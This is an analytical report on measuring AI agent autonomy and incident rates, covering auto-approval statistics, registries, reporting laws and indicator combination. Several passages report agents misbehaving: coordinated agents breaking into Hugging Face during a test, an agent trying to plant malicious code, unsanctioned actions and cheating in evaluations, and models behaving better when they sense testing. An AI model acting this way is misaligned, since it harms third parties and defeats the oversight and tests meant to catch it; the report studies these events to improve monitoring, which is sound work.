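According to Anthropic, people move from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting when something goes wrong, which would mean experienced users still supervise their agents. But some increase in interruptions is almost automatic, because users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt to stop a bad action that they could otherwise have refused. A fair comparison would add new users' refusals to their interruptions. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

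The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of mistakes. About 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 7% came from people who already had enough help to continue on their own.

The agent's own behavior also affects these figures. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. A developer could therefore lengthen turns by training a model to ask fewer questions, even if users had given it no new permissions.

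Claude classified 73% of tool calls from customers' agents as having some human involvement, 80% as having at least one safeguard, and 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. These human involvement figures are probably too high, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none. However, a person may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

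Small classification errors could distort the 0.8% of actions labelled irreversible, although chance barely affects the figure because the sample contains almost a million calls. If Claude mislabelled just 0.5% of reversible actions as irreversible and labelled every irreversible action correctly, the true share would be about 0.3%. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests rather than real events.

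### Why autonomy can seem to fall when it is rising

The longest turns in Claude Code got somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests two possible causes. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. The decline may therefore not indicate a retreat from agent autonomy.

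New users can lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length even if established users don't change their habits. Suppose newcomers account for half of all turns and none of theirs are long. The longest 0.1% of all turns are then the longest 0.2% of established users' turns, so the published figure drops to what used to be the 99.8th percentile.

If newcomers caused the decline, turns should have stayed as long as before among people who joined before January. If the end of the holidays caused it, those people's turns should have shortened too, and some of the earlier rise was probably seasonal. If users were really giving agents less autonomy, established users' turns would also have shortened, but the decline should last beyond January and come with less auto-approval. Anthropic has the data to check, but readers can't tell these cases apart from the overall chart.

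The same problem can reverse the trend in an average. In this example, the starting rates resemble Anthropic's and the rest is invented:

| | New users auto-approve | Experienced users auto-approve | New users' share of sessions | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20% | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| July | 25% | 45% | 80% | 29% |

Both groups grant more autonomy in July, but the overall rate falls because new users make up a larger share of the total. With January's mix of users, the rate would have risen to 35%. New users auto-approve 20 points less often, and their share is 30 percentage points higher in July, which lowers the overall rate by six points (0.30 × 20). This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in who is included.

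Following fixed cohorts, meaning groups of people who started at the same time, removes the effect because later arrivals can't join an earlier cohort. But people also grant more autonomy as they gain experience, so the cohorts must be compared at the same stage:

| Sessions so far | Joined in January | Joined in July |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 20% | 25% |
| About 750 | 40% | 45% |

Each row shows the real change of five points, however many people have joined. Reading down the January column would suggest that autonomy had doubled, when those users had only become more experienced. An analyst who can't wait for the July group to reach 750 sessions can compare only the first row, or calculate the overall rate with the January mix held constant.

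Cohorts don't remove every bias. Anthropic's figures on experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the beginning. People who dislike delegating may also stop using the agent early, which leaves a more trusting group at 750 sessions. Comparing the same users' habits in their first weeks and later corrects for these biases.

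Changes in the mix of work can also affect the share of irreversible actions. Anthropic sampled individual tool calls, so 200 edits to a file count 200 times as much as one payment. Software engineering made up nearly half of all calls. If it grew faster than other uses, the share of irreversible actions could fall even if agents in every industry were making more payments.

### Later data from Anthropic and OpenAI

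Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) measured autonomy in Claude Code across about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about 10 actions per prompt on average. The average was 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions and 8 when the user kept control of execution.

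The study also shows that an apparent difference in autonomy can come partly from differences in the mix of sessions. A typical prompt led to about five actions in sessions where Claude rated the user a novice at the task and 12 where it rated the user an expert, or 2.4 times as many. Among sessions with similar work, task value, month, occupation and model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert added only 9%, which compounds to about 1.4 times as many actions.

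Over those seven months, fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while writing and data analysis together doubled to about 20%. A trend in actions per prompt that isn't adjusted for this shift in tasks would reflect both the shift and any change in trust.

More seriously, the study covers only interactive sessions, where a person is there to write prompts. Anthropic notes that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. If companies moved their most trusted tasks to agents that run unattended, those tasks would disappear from the data, and the remaining sessions could show steady supervision while autonomy rose quickly overall.

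OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company's researchers often ran several agent sessions at once and gave agents increasingly complex tasks, while people still set priorities and judged results. OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measures how long agents ran, not what they achieved. OpenAI's researchers are also hardly typical users.

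Running time is, however, a useful measure of supervision. With 3.1 agent hours for every human hour, a researcher who did nothing but watch agents could give each agent hour about 19 minutes of attention. At 20 agent hours, the limit would be three minutes. Agents waiting for a program to finish need little watching, so the ratio can rise somewhat under supervised growth. But if people are still to check most consequential actions, it can't rise indefinitely unless the agents spend most of their time waiting or doing harmless work.

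### How the measures compare

The table gives the direction in which each measure would probably move under each trajectory.

| Measure | Supervised growth | Safe delegation | Unsafe delegation | Retreat | Main confounders | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task time horizon | Up | Up | Up | Probably up | Few long tasks; estimated human times | METR |
| Remote Labor Index | Up | Up | Up | Probably up | Choice of projects; judges' standards | Its makers and AI developers |
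| Longest 0.1% of turns | Up a little | Up | Up | Down | New users; faster models; holidays | Developers |
| Full auto-approval at equal experience | Flat | Up | Up | Down | Default settings; who keeps using the agent | Developers |
| Interruptions per turn | Flat | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Harder tasks; fewer approval requests | Developers |
| Tool calls with a person involved | Flat | Down | Down | Up | Growth of coding; errors in classification | Developers |
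| Agent hours per human hour | Up, then flat | Up | Up | Down | Time spent waiting | Developers and employers |
| Irreversible actions without approval | Flat | Up | Up sharply | Down | What counts as irreversible; later review | Developers and their customers |

The two capability measures are the easiest for outsiders to obtain but the least useful for telling the trajectories apart. Companies can keep improving models regardless of what users permit, and only a retreat caused by a loss of funding would clearly slow that improvement. Interruptions are ambiguous under both kinds of delegation, since they could fall because agents make fewer mistakes or because nobody is watching any more.

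Developers hold nearly all the useful data, and outside evaluators who get access to it can't always publish it. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and could share its main conclusions about risk. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it did this to protect information that could help other developers.

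In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score the code that runs an agent on its possible impact and built-in human oversight. They tried the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on some applications. The method needs no usage logs, so an outside researcher could apply it every six months to popular agents with public code. The scores would show how much autonomy a product allows by design, but users may switch on more or less than that.

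### Irreversible actions without approval

The trajectories differ most over what happens when a mistake can't be undone. The most direct measure would be

irreversible actions taken without a person's approval / all irreversible actions.

Anthropic's published percentages don't show how many irreversible actions agents take without human approval. Claude classified 27% of tool calls as having no human involved and 0.8% as irreversible. If the two were unrelated, about 2,200 of the sampled calls would have been both. The number could be close to zero if customers require approval for irreversible actions, or close to 8,000, roughly the total number of irreversible calls, if they have automated actions such as routine emails. Even when a person was involved, they may not have approved the action.

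The trend in unapproved irreversible actions also depends on the denominator. Suppose agents take 1 million actions in one year, of which 8,000 are irreversible, and 2,000 of those are unapproved. The next year they take 4 million actions, of which 16,000 are irreversible, and 8,000 of those are unapproved. Unapproved irreversible actions remain at 0.2% of all actions but rise from 25% to 50% of irreversible actions.

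The next table tests the measure with invented probabilities that each event happens within a year, and assumes the four trajectories start out equally likely. The value of information is in bits, and the last column gives the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe delegation.

| Event | Supervised growth | Safe delegation | Unsafe delegation | Retreat | Value of information | Unsafe to safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
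| Time horizon doubles | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Longest 0.1% of turns grow by half | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| Auto-approval at equal experience rises ten points | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 1.0 |
| Unapproved share of irreversible actions grows by half | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 1.7 |
| The same, in work where agents often fail | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 5.3 |

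Auto-approval at equal experience has a slightly higher value in bits than the other indicators, but the top three values are too close to rank. It would probably also rise earlier, because people are likely to stop approving file edits before they stop approving payments. The unapproved share of irreversible actions is nearly the same as the autonomy that defines the trajectories, so it is good evidence of which trajectory is under way but a poor early warning.

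The measure's supposed advantage is that it separates safe from unsafe delegation, but this depends on a guess about how likely a positive result is under safe delegation. Delegation might be safe because people hand over everything except the irreversible steps, or because agents have become reliable enough to take those steps too. If the probability is 0.2, the likelihood ratio is over 4. If it is 0.8, the ratio is about 1.1 and the measure barely separates the two. The value of information stays between about 0.35 and 0.47 bits across this range, so it barely reflects the problem.

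Counting unapproved irreversible actions only in work where agents often fail makes the measure less dependent on that guess, because it takes capability into account. Such actions are much less worrying in a task that agents complete correctly 999 times in 1,000 than in one where they fail three times in four. The restricted measure is the gap between capability and permission for each kind of work, counted only where permission exceeds capability. Developers could estimate it by matching their approval records with success rates for the same tasks. But success is difficult to judge outside software, so the measure would be least reliable in areas where agents are just starting to be used.

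A developer could also improve its score without making anyone safer. If it added a 30-second "undo" button to outgoing payments, a classifier might count them all as reversible, though nobody would be watching during those 30 seconds. The definition should list specific actions, such as payments to outsiders, deletions without a backup and messages to customers, and stay the same from year to year. An action should count as reversible only if someone would normally notice the mistake in time to undo it.

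## Indicators of incident trends

Outsiders can't observe the incident rate that separates safe from unsafe delegation. They see only reports, which combine it with two other quantities:

reported incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents reported

Dividing one year's figures by the previous year's gives the change in the rate:

change in incident rate = change in reports / (change in exposure × change in share reported)

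Suppose reports of agent incidents double in a year. Nobody publishes the number of actions agents take, but computing capacity is a rough substitute. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) uses chip sales to estimate how much capacity exists for running agents. If use grew as fast as capacity and people reported the same share of incidents, incidents per unit of use fell by 57%, to 2/4.6, or 0.43, of their earlier level.

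The next table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions. A value above 1 means that each unit of use became more dangerous.

| Growth in exposure | Share reported halves | Share reported stays the same | Share reported doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 2.6-fold | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 4.6-fold | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

The 2.6-fold figure is the growth in plain computing capacity, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists beside Li's estimate. The 1.5-fold row covers the possibility that most of the new chips serve chatbots or sit idle. If growth was 4.6-fold, the share of incidents that gets reported would have to fall by more than 57% to reverse the conclusion that agents became safer, but if growth was 2.6-fold, a fall of 23% would be enough. Journalists losing interest in routine mishaps could easily cause a fall of 23%.

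Chip capacity is a poor measure of how much agents are used. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as their arithmetic speed. This suits agents better than the usual comparison, but it still measures what chips could do. Actual use can grow much faster than capacity in some places. For example, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month.

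Even so, a rough correction is better than none. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's monthly count of incidents reported on X rose 4.9-fold in four months. At a steady 4.6-fold a year, chip capacity would grow about 1.7-fold in that time. The remaining rise, nearly threefold, would be due to riskier agents, more reporting or both, unless coding agents spread much faster than chips did. Most of the centre's later cases came from coding agents.

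### Driverless cars as a test

Nobody can check such corrections for agents, because nobody has the true numbers. California has them for driverless cars because it requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (April 2026) compares these reports with the AI Incident Database, whose crash reports come mostly from the media.

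The two records barely moved together. The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. Their correlation was 0.123, so one series accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. News takes time to appear, but shifting the series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation only to 0.199, which could still be chance. (The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025. Those dates cover 74 months, so one of the figures must be wrong.)

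The researchers also borrowed an idea from epidemiology. Health agencies often have to act on incomplete case counts, so they declare which phase an outbreak is in instead of waiting for an exact rate. The paper defines six phases for a type of AI incident:

| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody could detect one |
| Rare occurrence | Sporadic incidents at a very low rate for the amount of use |
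| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate is steady but high, and controls have made little difference |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue at a lower rate and do less damage |
| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and minor, and controls work |

Each phase calls for a different response, from watching for early signs to requiring reports and audits. A type of incident can return to an earlier phase if a control stops working. Unsafe delegation would appear as a rapid expansion of incidents, and safe delegation as a move towards the last two phases.

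When the researchers applied the same rules to both records, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062.

Some of that mismatch was unavoidable, because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. That put those months in the first phase, and the state's record had no months in that phase. In the other 39 months, the two records agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. This agreement is better than the kappa indicates, but still far too weak to guide a regulator.

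The database also missed most of the turning points. A statistical method found five abrupt shifts in the state's collisions and three in the media record, but only two coincided. One shift missing from the media record, in August 2023, probably reflects the upheaval that ended with the robotaxi company Cruise suspending its operations.

From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of media-reported incidents was flat, while incidents per million miles fell. The researchers conclude that increased mileage rather than worse driving kept the count up. That is plausible, but a decline in the rate of that size would appear by chance about 27% of the time (p = 0.274), so their data can't establish it.

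### The case for expert judgement

The researchers concluded that no formula applied to media reports alone can determine a phase, and that experts should decide, using the statistics as one input. In their driverless car example, an expert would discard incidents involving Teslas, because a person was supposed to be supervising those cars, and would notice that nearly all the rest were in California. The expert would then find three changes in the reports: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's first in June 2022, and the October 2023 crash after which Cruise left the market. The researchers say this reasoning recovered two of the most important shifts in the statistical analysis without using the state's data.

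The people who ran this demonstration had already seen the state's figures, and no panel of experts took part. A fair test would give a panel the media reports but withhold the figures. The reasoning also assumes that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents rises and falls with mileage. For agents, the equivalent assumption is the point in dispute. The paper acknowledges that its experts would identify changes in deployment, not in underlying risk.

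The paper's other case, deepfakes, has no official record to compare with. The analysis covers 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. It estimates exposure from the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, gradually discounting older interest, and adjusts for media attention using Google searches for "deepfake". Raw counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series jumped in March 2022 and stayed high through September 2025. An indicator that corrects for exposure and attention might therefore have given warning about a year earlier, although the analysis used data that nobody had in 2022.

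The jump remained under every setting the researchers tried. They take this as a sign that the method is sound enough to use as an input where no official record exists. But this stability doesn't show that the result is correct, and much the same method had failed against California's data. Popularity among programmers is also a weak guide to how many fakes people make. The phase is uncertain too. Under the six-phase rules, the period since 2022 is "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers overrode this with "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk at its source.

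A rise in incidents is more likely to persist among agents built on models that anyone can download than among agents that run on a few companies' servers. Developers can change the permissions of server-based agents overnight, so a rise in incidents could lead them to scale back deployment. Uber did this with its self-driving cars in 2018, when it suspended autonomous driving immediately after a test car killed a pedestrian, and incidents returned to normal within a year. Agents built on downloadable models are more like deepfake software, which nobody can recall after thousands of people have copied it.

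The public wants declarations about incident trends whether or not anyone can support them. Early in 2026, a blog post by the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed the finding to a "study".

### What registries reveal about autonomy and harm

The Agent Incident Registry appears to show that autonomy causes harm. Kumar and colleagues labelled each of its 487 records by how independently the agent acted. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, the share in which someone suffered real harm was 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that needed approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

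Those percentages mostly reflect how each event became public. Some records describe attacks and failures in ordinary use, which people usually notice because of the damage. Others describe weaknesses that researchers found and reported before anyone was hurt. Grouping the registry's figures this way gives:

| | Assistant | Needs approval | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
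| Harm in records from ordinary use | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |
| Harm in records from researchers | 1 of 76 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 117 | 2 of 26 |
| Harm in all records | 8% | 8% | 24% | 54% |
| Share of records from ordinary use | 8% | 8% | 31% | 56% |

The last two rows are nearly the same. Harm looks rare among assistants because researchers supplied 76 of the 83 assistant records. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted every group in the full catalogue to the same mix of sources, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise. Even these adjusted shares are uncertain, because two of the cells behind the 41% figure contain only one or two records.

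Even a fair comparison would not measure risk, because the registry can only show how often a record involves harm, and an insurer needs to know how often an agent action does. If fully autonomous agents took a hundred times as many actions as assistants, they could account for most of the registry's records and still be safer per action. The overall share of records involving harm also depends on which publishers are included. It rises from 24% to 40% when the ten websites that supplied the most records are removed.

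A second collection could be misread as showing the opposite, that agents are more dangerous under close supervision. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC. It classes 453 as low autonomy, with a person involved in each of the agent's contributions, and 242 as high. Wang and colleagues rightly draw no inference from these counts. Their definition of an agent includes chatbots and voice assistants, which far more people use than highly autonomous agents, and they excluded any case without an actual failure or harm.

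All 12 identified kinds of failure, such as exceeding what the user asked for, occurred at both low and high autonomy. At low autonomy, an image generator lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional portrait. At high autonomy, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Some high-autonomy incidents were irreversible and hurt people who had never used the agent. A registry could therefore track the share of incidents that are irreversible or affect bystanders, though it would need the same correction for how events become public.

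Their work also gives a rough idea of how many incidents the databases miss. Among incidents with "agent" in the title, 20 were in one database and 16 in the other, but only six were in both. Biologists use such overlaps to estimate animal populations. If the databases found incidents independently, the total would be about 20 × 16 / 6, or 53, of which the two together hold 30. Both probably rely on the same prominent news stories, which would increase the overlap and make 53 too low. Repeating the comparison every year would indicate whether coverage was improving, although a few dozen incidents are too few for a precise answer.

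### One break-in or 700?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research studied what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

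Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, define an incident as one documented departure from a rule by one agent or one coordinated group. On that definition the break-in counts once. Other reasonable units give very different totals:

| Counting unit | Total |
|---|---|
| Coordinated groups of agents | 1 |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 |
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 |
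| Messages and files they exchanged | Over 70,000 |

Suppose a database recorded 200 single-agent incidents in 2025, then another 200 in 2026 plus this break-in, which involved 700 agents. The number of incidents would have risen by 0.5%, while the number of agents involved would have grown to 4.5 times the 2025 figure. Both figures are correct, but the 700 agents were sharing information and following one another, so they are far from 700 independent signs that agents are becoming more dangerous. The best solution is to publish both the number of events and the number of agents in each.

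A registry also needs a rule for what counts as one incident. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents had used such boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. A registry could count these events as one incident or as three. They also happened during testing, so dividing them by customers' use of agents would compare incidents from one activity with usage from another.

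### How reporting laws will move the counts

New laws will make incident totals jump even if agents don't change. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the American rules, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes the European ones.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect, with incident reports due within 15 days |
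| 2 August 2026 | The EU's duty to report serious incidents with high-risk AI systems begins to apply |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect, with a 72-hour deadline for large developers |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | The EU's postponed requirements for high-risk systems take effect |

Suppose agents cause 100 serious incidents every year, 40 of them involving companies that a new law covers. Before the law, 10% of incidents become public, which makes 10 reports. Afterwards, the covered companies report 70% of their incidents, while the other companies' share stays at 10%. The total rises to 28 + 6 = 34 reports, a 3.4-fold increase with no change in risk.

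The count could rise further if the same event led to separate reports in California, New York and the EU and nobody merged them. Even within the EU, the reports won't form a single series, because developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the European Commission's AI Office under a separate code of practice. Shorter reporting deadlines can also cause incidents to be counted in an earlier quarter.

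Analysts can limit the break in the trend caused by mandatory reporting if they continue to count incidents that became public without a legal report and track mandatory reports in a separate series. A jump within weeks of a law's start, and only among the companies it covers, is almost certainly a change in reporting. A rise that continues a year later, or appears equally among companies outside the law, needs another explanation. After that first year, mandatory reports should be much better than media reports, as California's collision data are. To be as useful as those data, they would also need to come with a measure of how much agents are used, equivalent to mileage.

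### How many incidents are enough?

Serious incidents are rare, so chance can produce what looks like a trend. Suppose the number rises from 10 one year to 20 the next while exposure and reporting stay the same. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, each of the 30 incidents would have been equally likely to fall in either year, and they would split 20–10 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 10% of the time.

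| Incidents in the first and second year | p-value at equal exposure |
|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 0.30 |
| 10 and 20 | 0.10 |
| 20 and 40 | 0.01 |

A doubling from 10 to 20 incidents isn't significant at the usual 0.05 level. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 11% in the rate to a nearly fivefold rise. If exposure had grown 4.6-fold, the same counts would suggest that the rate had fallen. About 25 of the 30 incidents would then be expected in the second year if the rate were unchanged, but only 20 occurred, which gives a p-value of about 0.06 for a fall.

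Planners need to know which trajectory is under way, but a p-value is only evidence about whether the incident rate changed. Suppose the rate doubles under unsafe delegation and halves under safe delegation. With equal exposure and reporting, a rise from 10 to 20 incidents is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as probable under unsafe delegation as under safe delegation, but only 5.5 times as probable as under a trajectory with an unchanged rate. Small numbers are therefore less of an obstacle to telling safe from unsafe delegation than the p-value suggests.

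Errors in the other two terms are a bigger obstacle. If the share of incidents reported had quadrupled, a halved rate would produce the same rise from 10 to 20, and the ratio of 1,000 would be meaningless. Incidents also cluster, because many companies use the same model and one failure prompts journalists to look for more. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* reports that the variance in its data was 12 to 14 times the average, whereas the two would be equal if incidents were independent. Even if the variance were only three times the average, the p-value for counts of 10 and 20 would rise to 0.29 and the likelihood ratio would fall to about 10.

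### Surveys and near misses

A survey can avoid much of the reporting problem by asking a random sample of people what happened to them. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. News coverage can't directly inflate that figure, and the denominator is known. But the polls were only three months apart, and they cover all cyber incidents, so a rise in the small share that involves agents could go unnoticed.

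A similar survey of companies could ask whether they had lost money or data because of an agent in the past year, and how much they used agents. If 4% reported a loss one year and 6% the next, surveying 500 companies each year wouldn't be enough to distinguish the rise from chance (p = 0.15), but surveying 2,000 would (p = 0.004). Some companies won't know what their agents did, and others won't admit it, but this underreporting matters less for a trend if its rate stays about the same.

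Near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, are more common than harmful incidents and often come before them. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Only the caution of a volunteer maintainer, who refused the code, prevented damage, yet a database of harm would omit the attempt. The Hugging Face break-in also had precursors. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount that an agent left a note for other agents on 12 May and that an OpenAI team noticed problematic behaviour in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but nobody responded adequately.

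Voluntary reports of near misses are nevertheless a poor measure of trends, because careful companies may disclose more of them. NASA has collected voluntary reports from pilots and others in aviation for decades. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA warns against using these reports to estimate how often events occur or whether they are increasing. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends legal protection for companies that disclose near misses, which would help others learn from them but also cause a jump in the number of reports.

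Automatic records would be better than reports that someone has to decide to file. For example, a bank's payment system could log every agent payment it refuses, and the bank could then divide refusals by attempts. A rise from 20 to 60 refusals per million attempts would be an early sign of trouble, provided the bank hadn't tightened its rules.

### Open-source monitoring

Outsiders can also look for incidents without waiting for a company or journalist to report them. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in security, open-source intelligence and AI about how to detect agents operating outside human control. They list 12 kinds of publicly or partly visible trace and rate each for feasibility and value. Transcripts of misbehaviour that users post online, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience collects, rate high on both, as does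 output that goes far beyond what a task required. Incident databases rate just as high on feasibility but only medium on value, and activity at an inhuman pace rates low on value.

These ratings are expert opinion, and Bollinger and colleagues say no one has validated their framework against a real case. This kind of monitoring is designed to find individual events early, so it reveals little about their rate. A team that doubled its staff would probably find more cases regardless of how the agents behaved. Coverage also shrinks as people move agents from cloud services to their own computers, where outsiders can see less. If the riskiest users moved first, public traces could decline while the danger grew.

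One finding about delegation is that, as agents prove useful, people check the agents' work less carefully and give up decisions they never meant to hand over. This could make incidents more damaging even if agents became no more error-prone, and the public would see few signs of it until something went wrong.

### Rates from controlled tests

Controlled tests have a known number of runs, and testers can run them before a model has any customers. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the UK institute's 122 test runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them across 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two across 35. The institute had switched on internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the 8% of runs with a violation isn't an estimate for ordinary use. But repeating the same test on later models would show a real trend. After its own agents reached outside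 systems during tests, Anthropic recreated the conditions and found that newer models acted harmfully in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The tracker is too new to show a trend, and cheating on a task isn't the same as causing harm.

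With differences that large, a composition effect can distort the average test rate, as it can with auto-approval. If everyone used Astra, the average would be 0.8%. If 5% of use then moved to Gemini 3.8 Flash, perhaps because it was cheaper, the average would rise to 3.9%, though neither model had changed. The useful indicator is therefore each model's test rate weighted by its share of use, but developers rarely publish those shares.

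Test rates can also fall without any improvement outside tests, because a model may behave better when it infers that it is being tested. They don't account for what users permit an agent to do, which affects how much damage a failure does. Falling test rates are also weak reassurance given that Lemieux and Abouzeid's other cases come from training and internal use, where the safeguards that protect customers were sometimes missing.

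### Ranking the measures

The table ranks these measures by likelihood ratio, using invented probabilities that each event happens within a year.

| Event | Safe delegation | Unsafe delegation | Unsafe to safe | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful incidents per million agent actions rise by half | 0.05 | 0.70 | 14 | Developers, or regulators with usage data |
| Companies' losses per unit of use, from a survey, rise by half | 0.10 | 0.60 | 6 | Any large polling organisation |
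| Automatically blocked actions per million attempts rise by half | 0.15 | 0.60 | 4 | Developers and employers |
| Test failure rates, weighted by use, rise by half | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 | Testers, if developers share usage data |
| An expert panel declares rapid expansion | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 | Anyone who can convene one |
| Mandatory reports double | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.6 | Regulators |
| Open-source monitors find twice as many cases | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.5 | Anyone |
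| Incidents in media-based databases double | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.4 | Anyone |
| The harmful share of registry records rises ten points | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.2 | Registries |
| Voluntary near-miss reports double | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.0 | Whoever collects them |

The top four indicators all divide by some measure of use, and the raw counts are all near the bottom. That difference would remain even if the guesses changed a lot, but neighbouring rows are too close to rank. Without exposure data, the expert panel would probably fall to the level of the reports it reads.

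Mandatory reports would move from sixth place to first if the law also required companies to report how many actions their agents took. Until then, a survey of companies is the best measure that outsiders could start on their own. The survey would take a year or more to show a trend, so anyone who has to decide sooner will depend mostly on test rates. These are weaker evidence, but they can change before a model is released.

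## Combining indicators and setting alarm thresholds

Suppose the maker of a popular coding agent changes a default setting so that the agent runs commands without asking. Within months, auto-approval rises, turns get longer, each person runs more agents at once, fewer actions wait for approval, and more firms say in a survey that they trust agents. Suppose an analyst had already assigned each of these five indicators a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of fast-rising autonomy. If the indicators were independent, the analyst could multiply the ratios to get 2⁵, or 32 to 1. But if all five changes followed automatically from the new setting, they count as one piece of evidence, and the combined ratio is still only 2 to 1.

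### Indicators with a common cause

An analyst can multiply likelihood ratios only if each one takes into account the signs that have already appeared. Once auto-approval has risen, longer turns might have a probability of 0.9 if autonomy is rising fast and 0.8 if it isn't. The ratio for longer turns is then 1.125 instead of 2. If the other three signs also have ratios of 1.125, all five together give 2 × 1.125⁴, or about 3.2 to 1.

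An analyst who ignores the overlap can be confidently wrong. Suppose each of the five signs has a probability of 0.6 if autonomy is rising fast and 0.3 if it isn't, and they always appear together. When autonomy isn't rising fast, all five will still appear 30% of the time, and the analyst will report 32-to-1 evidence that it is. If the signs were independent, this would happen only 0.2% of the time.

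*E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) shows which ways of combining evidence remain valid when the relationship between the pieces is unknown. E-values, which include likelihood ratios, measure evidence against a hypothesis. If that hypothesis is true, an e-value's expected value is at most 1, so its chance of reaching 32 is at most 1 in 32. Averaging several e-values always keeps the expected value at or below 1. Multiplying them is guaranteed to do so only if they are independent or each one takes the earlier ones into account. If five e-values of 2 all repeat one fact, their product is 32, but the evidence is worth only 2, which is their average.

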